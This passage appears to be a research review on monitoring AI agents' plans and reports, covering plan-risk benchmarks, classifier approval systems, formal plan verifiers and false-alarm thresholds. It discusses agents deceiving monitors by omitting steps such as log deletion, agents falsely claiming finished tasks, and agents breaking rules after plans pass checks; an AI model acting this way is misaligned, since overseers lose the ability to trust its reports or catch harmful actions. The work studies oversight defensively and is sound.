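| Warning in the prompt | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The warning mostly made the models distrust advisers in general, since they lost nearly as much with helpful advisers (15.6 points) as they gained with malicious ones (18.1 points). If all failures are equally bad, the warning is worthwhile only when at least 46% of advisers are malicious. The threshold for the harness is 32%.

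An agent that ignored all advice would have succeeded about 71% of the time in both columns, slightly above the harness's average of 70.4%. So although the harness looks much better than the warning, much of its effect was the same as ignoring the advice. Merging code was an exception. The models succeeded at this task 66.7% of the time unaided. With the harness, they succeeded 63.3% of the time with malicious advice and 83.3% with helpful advice, so they kept part of the benefit of good advice and avoided most of the harm from bad advice. Their value estimates also separated good choices from bad ones most clearly in this task.

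The value of τ also matters. At 0.2, success under malicious advice fell to 1.4%, far below the result with no protection. An operator would need to know how capable the agent is before using the harness. For a plan monitor, the corresponding number might be how often agents of this kind write sound plans.

### Giving way to a user

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, can separate better judgement from general distrust more cleanly. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Correction or Manipulation?* to seven models under pressure from simulated users. Each model first answered a set of exam questions. A user then told it to change its answer, sometimes to a correct one and sometimes to a wrong one. The wording was the same in both cases except for the answer and any source cited.

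If H is how often the model gives way when the user is right, and F is how often it gives way when the user is wrong, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling correction from manipulation, and a higher c means it is more reluctant to give way to anyone. If only c changes, the monitor has a new threshold but is no better at telling the two apart.

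The two GPT-6 models in the study, Luna and Luna Pro, had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave way to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 96–100% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, so its d′ can't be estimated reliably.

Basta and colleagues tried to improve three of the models by instructing them to treat the user's word only as a reason to re-check, and to change an answer only for an argument or fact that survives the check. When a user claimed authority, Llama's rate of giving way fell from 97% to 11% if the user was wrong, but also from 99% to 38% if the user was right. Calculated from these rounded rates, c went from about −2.1 to 0.8 and d′ from about 0.4 to 0.9. The increase in d′ is sensitive to small changes in the rates: if the 99% had been 98%, the starting value would have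 been 0.2. Llama's d′ improved most clearly for users who cited a source, and the researchers attribute part of that improvement to Llama having started so close to 100%.

The instruction made GPT-6 Luna give way less often under every kind of pressure, but it did not improve the model's sensitivity, which fell by 0.37 when the user simply disagreed. Ministral 3B gave way about as often as before, and its sensitivity fell by 0.50 when the user claimed authority. Apart from improving Llama's results, the instruction either made models more distrustful in general or had no useful effect.

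When users cited a textbook, which the models couldn't look up, five of the seven models gave way more readily than when users simply disagreed, and four became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Stronger wording added little. A plan that mentions "the company's retention policy" might similarly reassure a monitor, even if no such policy exists.

A second study gave the models a rule that didn't depend on judging the user. As customer-support agents, they could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Llama, which had abandoned almost any correct answer under pressure, never broke the rule in 960 conversations without valid verification, and neither did four other models. Ministral 3B broke it in 58 of 672, usually after the user claimed authority. This suggests that, instead of having the monitor adjust its trust in a plan's author,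 the operator could tell it to raise an alarm unless the system itself confirms that a backup exists.

### True but selective messages

An agent can leave log deletion out of its plan without writing anything false. None of the experiments above isolates this case. The malicious advisers in Robinson and colleagues' study sometimes misled by emphasis, for example by praising a classic car's low price, which the helpful adviser treated as a warning sign, but the researchers didn't report such advice separately. No published study appears to give language models true but selective messages and vary the author's motive. The nearest test is Henry's answer "Reading", but the story given to the models included what he had left out.

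The theory is more developed. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a researcher with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. In their mathematical model, credulous listeners learn quickly from cooperative speakers, but persuasive speakers easily mislead them. Vigilant listeners learn more slowly but get closer to the truth, because they consider what else the speaker could have said.

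Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, make a similar idea precise. Their speaker wants listeners to believe a goal state *w\**, which may differ from the true state *w*, and values a message *u* at

ln P(*w* | *u*) + β × ln P(*w\** | *u*),

where both probabilities are those of a literal listener. When β is 0 the speaker only wants to inform. When it is above 0, a listener who expects the strongest available evidence can take its absence to mean that it doesn't exist, so a weak argument in favour can backfire.

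Suppose the goal state in the migration example is that the logs survive, and the chance of deletion again starts at 20%. The agent can either say truthfully what will happen to the logs or say nothing, with no penalty for either, and it picks each message with probability proportional to the exponential of the message's value. With β at 0, silence is reassuring, as before, and lowers the probability of deletion to about 9%. With β at 1, an agent that will delete the logs never says so, and silence raises the probability to 39%, because an agent that would keep them had a good reason to mention it. If writing the reassurance carries the same penalty as the explicit denial did in the earlier example, silence raises the probability to only 23%. So silence should reassure a reader who trusts the author but alarm one who knows the author is seeking approval.

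People don't reliably trust an author less when the author has a motive. Robinson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Fang and colleagues as showing that listeners aren't vigilant about pragmatic inferences that a speaker can exploit. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which false information was no more persuasive than accurate but slanted information. An author with something to hide may therefore gain little by lying instead of selecting facts.

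Economists have studied the same problem in cases where the reader can verify the evidence. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which an informed sender chose what to disclose from a larger pool of evidence. They separately measured the effects of selecting evidence and concealing it, and the results confirmed the main qualitative predictions of their theory. A plan monitor faces both selection and concealment, since an agent can choose which steps to describe and can also describe very few.

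### Doubting a claim and doubting a silence

In all the experiments with language models, the reader has a claim to evaluate, such as a product recommendation or a proposed answer, so a suspicious reader knows what to check. But a monitor that is suspicious of a plan may still never think of logs that the plan doesn't mention.

The correct response also differs, because discounting a recommendation means giving less weight to something the author wrote, while the monitor reading the logs has to drop a reassuring inference it made itself. A warning about the author may not lead the monitor to drop that inference if it never treats the inference as something the author conveyed. The value estimates in Robinson and colleagues' study have the same limitation, since they helped the agents reject a bad choice that was presented to them.

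Information about motives could still help a monitor work out which omissions would benefit the author, though these experiments didn't test this. An agent that earns a reward for finishing quickly has a reason to skip the backup, and one that has already done something its operator prohibited has a reason to delete the logs. A prompt that describes the agent's incentives might therefore lead the monitor to consider the right missing step. A bare warning that the agent could be malicious doesn't indicate which step to look for, and judging by the evidence from advice and user pressure, it would probably add many false alarms.

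## Monitors that read an agent's plan or report

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, tested models on a task very close to plan monitoring. In their benchmark, Pre-Exec Bench, a model reads an agent's full sequence of planned tool calls before any of them has run. It labels the plan harmless or risky, and if the plan is risky, it names the type of risk and explains it.

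A language model wrote each harmless plan, and a model, usually a different one, altered a copy to insert a risk. Three experts reviewed every pair, and only pairs that all three approved stayed in the benchmark. The final set has 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones.

### Faults that are visible in the plan

The models that inserted the risks used four methods. They changed a single action, replaced several consecutive actions with malicious ones, cut the plan off partway and gave it a harmful ending, or replaced the middle while keeping the original last action. In the database migration, the fourth method might produce a plan that exports the data, sends the customer table to a competitor, and then tests the new database as originally planned.

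None of these methods simply deletes a step. A replacement could swap a backup for a harmful step, but a monitor could flag the harmful step without detecting that the backup is missing. Pre-Exec Bench therefore measures how well monitors detect commissions, and its detection rates don't apply to omissions.

Huang and colleagues report each model's detection rate and overall accuracy. The false alarm rates in the table follow from those two figures and the number of plans of each kind.

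| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 92% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 54% | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.3% | 49% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.2% | 31% | 0.41 |
| Safiron | 97.3% | 7% | 0.91 |

GPT-5 flagged nearly every plan, so its accuracy was only 42.5%. A monitor that passed every plan unread would have scored 59.9%.

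Most of the models here erred towards suspicion, although the experiments on partial lists suggested that models might trust a plan too much. GPT-5 may have assumed that the harmless plans listed every step, and so objected that they lacked safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm a payment. It may also have counted more things as risky than the benchmark's designers did. The error rates are consistent with both explanations, so an operator would need to read the alarms to distinguish them.

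The last column uses a measure that OpenAI has applied to monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions:

Combined score = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that flags every plan or no plans scores 0, and one that flags plans at random scores at most 0.25 on average. GPT-5's score shows that its 99% detection rate is nearly worthless on this benchmark. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 get almost the same score, although they make quite different errors.

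Huang and colleagues trained Safiron, a small model, to detect harmful plans using about 20,000 synthetic plans. The mix of examples mattered more than their number. Changing the ratio of harmless to harmful plans from 3:1 to 1:4 raised detection by 15–20 points, while expanding the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 examples often added only 2–5 points.

Its result shows that training can improve detection without causing many false alarms, at least for familiar faults, since the risks in the training and test plans were inserted by the same four methods. The researchers say they kept the benchmark out of training, but one filter they tried on the training data had been trained on reviewers' decisions about benchmark plans, so the separation wasn't complete. *StepGuard* (2026) points out that the training labels apply to whole plans, not individual steps. Labelling steps would help with a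 bad action but not with an omission such as a missing backup, because there is no step to label.

### Agents that report work they haven't done

A monitor can also read an agent's report after the work is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have finished a task but the system's state shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of one. A monitor that assumes the agent is informed and honest could miss this false statement, just as it could miss the omission in a plan that is true but leaves out log deletion.

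Advani studied 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by eight families of models. A program had already compared each run's final database with the required result, and Advani sorted the agents' closing messages by matching phrases such as "has been" and "I cannot". A manual check of 200 messages matched this sorting in 91.5% of cases. The study also covered AppWorld, where older models use email, payment and shopping apps and record success or failure in a status field.

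| Setting | Failed runs | Agent claimed success | Agent admitted failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% |

The remaining customer-service messages were ambiguous. About 6% of all customer-service runs, including the successful ones, were false successes. The AppWorld row excludes runs with no recorded status and two agent designs that never reported failure, so its percentages aren't comparable with the others.

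GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed customer-service runs, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. In its written reasoning for these cases, Qwen tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. A monitor that read this reasoning would have found only further assurance that the action had worked.

### How the judges did

Advani asked five language models to judge whether the agent had completed its task. Each judge's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing scores 0.5. The best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.640. Asking the judges to verify five criteria or to go through the run turn by turn made little difference. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

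Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with it, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B scored about 0.53. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. However, each judge still gave a single verdict on the whole run. Fox and colleagues found that a list of facts helped much more when the judge had to rule on each fact, which Advani didn't test.

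A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. But it relied on vocabulary specific to each set of tasks, and scored below 0.70 when transferred between airline and retail tasks. Advani also reports that, if each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the runs in the judge's test and about 7% in the classifier's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would have caught only about 22% of the false successes.

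The AppWorld result is even less informative about the judges. Their best score there was 0.54, but they were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and every run in that test had failed. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored about 0.5, because the test rewarded judges for ranking false successes above failures that the agent had admitted.

### Trusting the report, or having nothing to check it against

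Advani attributes the customer-service results to judges treating a confident closing message as evidence of completion. When a judge compared two failed runs, it usually rated the one where the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed. That alone doesn't prove the wording mattered, because an agent that admits failure may also have acted differently during the run.

In a small experiment, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident claims of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each reversed its verdict on 11 of 45 runs. Only the agent's account of its work had changed, so in those cases the judges were reading cooperatively.

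Cooperative reading can't be the whole explanation. If it were, hiding the closing message should have solved most of the problem, but doing so raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.521, and it slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. When Advani removed everything the agent had written and left the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, no judge scored above 0.605. The judges were also poor at working out from the tool record whether the agent had done what the customer wanted.

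Some of the remaining errors may come from missing evidence. A database query would have settled many of these cases, but none of the judges Advani tested could make one. The nearest evidence on whether such access helps comes from the telecom setting, where the simulated customer can check the state independently and only 15 of the 442 failed runs were false successes. Advani treats the customer's check as a possible explanation for the low count, but telecom tasks also differ from the rest in other ways. If the check did help, it did so by changing what agents claimed, because the judges played no part in that count.

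A plan monitor can look up only some of what it needs to know. Before an agent starts a server migration, the monitor could check whether a recent backup exists or whether a clean-up script is due to run on the old server, but it cannot look up whether the agent will delete the logs.

### Hiding the agent's explanations

An operator can keep an agent's wording from swaying the monitor by hiding that wording from the monitor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model approves or blocks actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the tools' results. The explanations are hidden so that the agent can't argue, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved an action.

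In Anthropic's tests, showing the classifier the agent's explanations and tool results made it worse at judging real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Both were added together, so the test didn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Hiding the user's messages along with the explanations and tool results produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

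The classifier runs a quick first pass that is biased towards blocking, then a second pass that reasons carefully about whatever the first one flagged.

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

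With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The table also shows a limit of OpenAI's combined measure. On the real actions, the first stage alone scores slightly higher than the full system (about 0.85 against about 0.83), even though it would block 850 of the 10,000 harmless actions and the full system would block 40.

Hiding the agent's words from the classifier kept it from over-interpreting them, but it could still over-interpret the user's. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but read too much into something the user had said. For example, it sometimes treated a request like "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned and which can overwrite the project's history.

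The classifier made this mistake despite an instruction against it. Under its prompt, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, which is in effect a literal reading of the user's permission. Anthropic tried to correct the remaining errors by changing the prompt, but found no version that did more good than harm. It gives no figures for these attempts, but they are the closest thing to a report on literal reading by a monitor in everyday use.

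Better evidence seems to have helped more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and new rules for handling data. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that improvement came on attacks Anthropic had already seen, but the classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic doesn't say how the changes affected false alarms.

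The same article compares the classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests for permission. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may read plans more closely or prefer a different approach.

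Judging commands instead of plans also changes which omissions matter. An agent can leave log deletion out of its plan, but it can't delete the logs without issuing a command, and auto mode's default rules cover actions that make a system harder to monitor. Skipping the backup involves no command, so the classifier would have to detect, when the agent began to move the data, that no backup had been made.

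### Allowing only what the plan lists

A formal rule can catch a missing backup without any inference from silence. In a system by He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, the agent writes its plan in a small programming language. Before any tool runs, a verifier checks that every possible path through the plan obeys the operator's rules. One rule for an airline is that an agent must confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of a trip before cancelling it:

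∀ *c*: Cancel. ∃ *c′*: NoFlown. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ same reservation ∧ result of *c′* = true

The rule requires every call that cancels a reservation to come after a call that checked the same reservation and found no flown flights. In an example from He and colleagues, an agent plans to look up a reservation, check how old it is and cancel it. The verifier rejects the plan because the flown-flight check is missing. A similar rule for the migration could require a successful backup before the agent loads any data onto the new server.

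The verifier is limited by the quality of its rules, as a checklist monitor is by its list. A language model drafted the rules for each of three benchmarks, and the researchers corrected them. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 rules.

Agents can also break the rules after their plans pass verification. On 50 airline tasks with unverified plans, GPT-5.4-mini agents broke the rules 13 times and Gemini 3 Flash agents 27 times. Verifying the plans reduced this only to 10 and 24. When the researchers added a library of ready-made sub-plans, the totals were 12 and 22, even though 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans passed verification. Most of the remaining violations therefore probably occurred when agents departed from their plans. The violations stopped only when the researchers added a second monitor that checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any that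 would break one.

With that monitor in place, no agent broke a rule on any of the 207 tasks. This is limited evidence of the monitor's effectiveness, because the researchers counted violations using the same rules it enforces, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The agents' continued usefulness on the customer-service tasks is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative. On a set of harder office and file-handling tasks, it completed 18.6% with the monitor and 30.2% with no guardrail, but only 11.6% of the unguarded runs both succeeded and followed the rules.

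These results come from a mode in which the agent may depart from its plan as long as it breaks no rule. If no one has written a rule about logs, the agent can still delete them. He et al. also describe a strict mode that blocks every tool call the plan doesn't allow at that point, but they report no results for it. In this mode, a monitor that sees no log deletion in the plan can safely infer that the agent won't call the deletion tool, even if the plan's author is dishonest.

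The guarantee covers only the calls themselves. If the plan lists "run the migration script" and that script deletes the logs, strict mode lets it run unless someone has described the script's effects accurately. Auto mode's prompt tells the classifier to judge what a script does, not just the command that starts it.

Strict mode would also block some harmless actions. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer asks an agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. The plan covers only the cancellation, so strict mode refuses the lookup even though it breaks no rule.

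## Harmless omissions and the cost of false alarms

The reservation lookup that strict mode blocks is a harmless omission, a step that an honest agent leaves out of its plan without causing damage. A monitor that reads plans literally and flags unlisted steps will flag many plans like this one, so its false alarm rate depends on how often honest agents leave out such steps. No published study appears to have measured how often they do.

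Even rare omissions add up. Suppose a monitor checks each plan for *n* steps, and a sound plan leaves out each of them with probability *p*, independently of the others. If every gap raises an alarm, the false alarm rate is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2%, an invented figure, a monitor that checks 5 steps flags about 10% of sound plans. A monitor that checks 38 steps, roughly the number of facts Fox and colleagues checked per consultation, flags 54%. The closest real evidence is about how agents follow plans that other people wrote and how they describe work they have finished.

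### Following someone else's plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software bugs. Its standard instructions contain a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The researchers ran four models with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations of the plan. Two variations dropped a phase, either reproduction or validation. The other four each made one change: adding runs of the project's existing tests, adding a summary of the changes, moving the patch ahead of the reproduction test, or repeating the standard plan every five steps.

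A program labelled each action with its phase, and three scores compared the labels with the plan:

Coverage = planned phases that appear in the run ÷ planned phases

Order = largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order ÷ planned phases

Fidelity = planned phases ÷ all phases that appear in the plan, the run or both

Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result has covered two of the four phases. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance is 0.63.

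The table gives average scores for the runs in which the researchers repeated the plan every five steps. In each cell, the first score is for runs that fixed the bug and the second is for runs that didn't.

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
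| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.81 |

Even with these reminders, GPT-5 mini skipped about one phase in four. Devstral skipped almost nothing but did more than the plan listed. Its fidelity was 0.80, the score for a run with one extra kind of activity. The extra activity was mostly running the project's existing tests, and Devstral's fidelity rose to 1.00 when the plan included those tests.

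With reminders, DeepSeek-V3's compliance rose and the other models' stayed about the same, but all four models fixed more bugs. The order scores are close to the coverage scores, so agents mostly followed the planned order in the phases they carried out. Under the standard plan without reminders, the DeepSeek models often wrote a test before looking at the code.

The plan variation that omits the reproduction phase comes closest to a harmless omission. GPT-5 mini and Devstral often wrote reproduction tests anyway, though less consistently than when they had no plan. A monitor that assumed the plan was complete would have wrongly predicted that the models would skip these tests, and one that raised an alarm over every unlisted step would have flagged good practice.

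Departing from a plan can also help. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs. Across repeated runs, each model fixed between 4 and 16 bugs only when it had no plan. Liu and colleagues inspected bugs of this kind and found that agents following the plan had written faulty reproduction tests and then got stuck trying to satisfy them.

None of these scores measures how often agents leave steps out of their plans, because the agents didn't write the plan. An agent that skips the reproduction test has departed from an instruction, whereas one that writes its own plan and then runs existing tests it hadn't listed has described its work incompletely. An agent can do one without the other. For example, GPT-5 mini might leave the reproduction test out of its own plan and then follow that plan exactly. The phases are also coarse. Liu and colleagues labelled anything outside the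 known phases "general", which would probably include log deletion.

The same distinction applies to the results of *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), a study of the files in which developers tell coding agents how to work on a project. The researchers checked 2,053 instructions against the code changes that agents made in real projects. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to, but they always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. Both of these last figures are rough, because half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and only 71.3% of the checking scripts that the researchers inspected worked as intended.

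Voria and colleagues also had to exclude many clear instructions that leave no trace in the finished files, such as "run the linter" (a linter checks code for common mistakes). A study of omissions from plans would have the same problem unless it recorded every command the agent ran.

### Describing one's own work

Research on plans that agents write themselves has so far not examined whether agents list every step they take. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses the term "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap" for a mismatch between an agent's declared plan and what it does, but it examines whether agents keep to the general planning approach they chose. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) defines a "missing rate", the share of steps in a human-written plan that a model's plan lacks. This rate doesn't distinguish steps the agent would take without listing them from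 steps it would never take.

The largest body of evidence on incomplete descriptions comes from pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted with a written explanation. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests written by agents. They used a formula to score whether each description's length suited the amount of code changed, whether the file types it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the task. The formula classed 406 descriptions (1.7%) as clearly mismatched.

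On 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, 74% of the formula's flags were correct, and it found 55% of the clear mismatches. If those rates held generally, the true share would be nearer 2.4%, but the labelled sample wasn't a simple random one.

Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by type. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that the code didn't contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were generic or placeholder text. The pattern varied by agent, with omissions making up 52.8% of the faults for Cursor and false claims making up 74.0% for GitHub Copilot.

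Neither the 1.7% nor the 22.0% is the rate of harmless omission. The 1.7% combines omissions with false claims. The 22.0% is a share of the descriptions that the researchers already considered faulty, not of all descriptions, and it covers only significant changes. A description that doesn't mention a renamed variable or a reformatted file could count as accurate, yet a literal monitor would flag it. Multiplying the two figures doesn't give the rate either, because the 432 cases include partial mismatches that the 1.7% leaves out.

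Pull request descriptions are also mostly written after the code is finished, so the writer can consult it. An agent planning a migration doesn't yet know what it will find on the old server, so plans probably leave out more than pull request descriptions do.

Agents may also summarize whole tasks less well than they describe single changes. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents' messages about individual changes matched the code better than people's did (a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68), but agents' descriptions of whole pull requests matched those messages slightly less well than people's did (0.86 against 0.88). A plan is more like a pull request description, but the difference between agents and people is small, and similarity scores don't show what an agent left out.

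### Ten harmful plans in ten thousand

Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 plans and 10 of them hide a harmful step. The table shows what different false alarm rates would mean in practice. Nobody appears to have measured such rates on plans, so the table uses the operating points of the clinical judges that Fox and colleagues tested.

| Stand-in for the plan monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Harmful plans caught | False alarms | Alarms per harmful plan caught |
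| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate checks, alarm on critical facts only | 24.6% | 2.7% | 2.5 | 270 | 111 |
| Optimised prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 3.7 | 619 | 169 |
| Yes/no judge, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 4.2 | 3,207 | 759 |

All three monitors miss more than half of the harmful plans, and more than 99% of their alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. The separate checks are worth using only if preventing one harmful step justifies about 110 false alarms. Switching to the optimised prompt catches 1.2 more harmful plans, with about 280 additional false alarms for each. Switching from there to the yes/no judge catches another 0.5, with nearly 4,800 additional false alarms for each. An operator might accept 280 false alarms per extra catch to protect a customer database, but few would accept 4,800 to protect a set of logs.

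If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them takes about 23 hours for the separate checks and about 268 hours for the yes/no judge. This assumes that the reviewer judges correctly, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do.

The borrowed rates could be wrong in either direction. The 2.7% comes from 3 false alarms on 112 clean notes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, or 90 to 760 false alarms. On real notes from commercial scribes, where the separate checks flagged far more sound notes, the same calculation gives 5.2 harmful plans caught and about 2,240 false alarms. The detection rates in the table cover omissions of every severity. For omissions of critical facts alone, the rates were 39.7% for the separate checks and 58.9% for the optimised prompt. If a harmful step in a plan resembles a missing critical fact, these methods would catch 4.0 and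 5.9 of the 10 harmful plans, respectively.

The share of harmful plans matters as much. If 100 of the 10,000 plans contained a hidden harmful step, about one in 12 alarms from the separate checks would be real, compared with one in 111 if only 10 did. An operator with a new agent has little basis for choosing between those assumptions.

### Fewer alarms or cheaper ones

The separate checks already raise alarms only for consequential omissions. The wider rule, which included supporting facts, would catch 5.9 of the 10 harmful plans and raise about 3,570 false alarms. Ignoring the supporting facts avoids about 3,300 of those false alarms but misses 3.4 more harmful plans. The operator also has to decide beforehand which steps are consequential. The monitor would miss a harmful step that nobody thought to grade, and it would miss damage that builds up over several steps that each look minor.

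The monitor could instead ask the agent a question, such as "Will you delete anything on the old server?", and let the plan proceed if the answer is satisfactory. An honest agent can reply in seconds, so asking 270 questions would cause much less delay than blocking 270 migrations. The reply also states explicitly what the plan omitted, so someone can check it later.

However, a dishonest agent can lie, and the question reveals what the monitor is looking for. Honest agents may also give wrong answers. False claims were the most common fault in the pull requests, and GPT-5 mini skipped about a quarter of the phases in a plan even though it kept receiving the plan. If an agent responds to a question by adding a backup to its plan, something still has to check that the backup exists before the data is moved.

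Checking each flagged plan a second time reduces false alarms but also misses more harmful plans. Running the optimised prompt on all 10,000 plans, and the separate checks only on the plans it flags, would cost about $740 at Fox and colleagues' prices, compared with $4,500 for running the separate checks on every plan. If the two methods made their errors independently, on average 17 false alarms would remain and only 0.9 of the 10 harmful plans would still trigger an alarm.

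The errors of the optimised prompt and the separate checks are probably not independent. The prompt caught at least one omission in 77 of the 112 consultations, and the separate checks also caught at least one in 52 of those 77, compared with about 41 if the two were independent. Using one to check the other would therefore keep more of the real detections than independence would predict, but it might also keep more of the false alarms. Claude Code's two-stage classifier also had fewer false alarms but missed some real cases as a result.

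A second model that reads the same plan has no new evidence, and it may invent faults, as models trained to criticise sometimes do. It would be more useful if it could look up facts that the first model lacked, such as whether a recent backup exists.

### Setting a limit on false alarms

An operator can also start from the number of false alarms it can tolerate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to turn such a limit into a threshold. Their monitor receives a safety score from another model and raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold. To choose the threshold for a plan monitor, the operator would need *n* plans that people have confirmed to be sound. It would then pick the highest threshold for which

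(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ ε,

where *k* is the number of those sound plans that the monitor flags and ε is the limit. With 999 sound plans and a limit of 1%, the monitor may flag at most 9 of them. With fewer than 99 plans, no threshold can meet a 1% limit, even if it flags none of them.

This rule keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average, so an unlucky set of plans can still produce a threshold whose false alarm rate is above the limit. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen level of confidence, but it needs more data. For 95% confidence in a 1% limit, the operator needs about 300 sound plans with no false alarms.

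In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, these thresholds kept false alarms within the limit for mathematical solutions and for potentially harmful conversations. The share of faults caught depended on the score. With a false-alarm limit of about 30% on one model's mathematical solutions, monitors caught more than 90% of faults using scores from a model trained to check each step, but only about 50% using scores based on the solving model's confidence in its own words.

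The method therefore controls false alarms without making the monitor better at recognising harmful plans. If the scores are poor, a low limit can greatly reduce detection. At the next stricter threshold, the optimised prompt had a false alarm rate of 0.9% but detected only 14.3% of harmful plans. In the example of 10,000 plans, that threshold would reduce false alarms from 619 to 90 and the harmful plans caught from 3.7 to 1.4. At the separate checks' detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.025% for half of all alarms to be real. Even the average guarantee would require more than 4,000 sound plans at that rate.

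The guarantee also holds only if the plans used to set the threshold resemble the ones the monitor will read. For example, the optimised prompt's threshold did not work on the commercial scribes' notes until Fox and colleagues reset it. If an agent starts writing shorter plans after an update, its operator would need to collect and label a new set.

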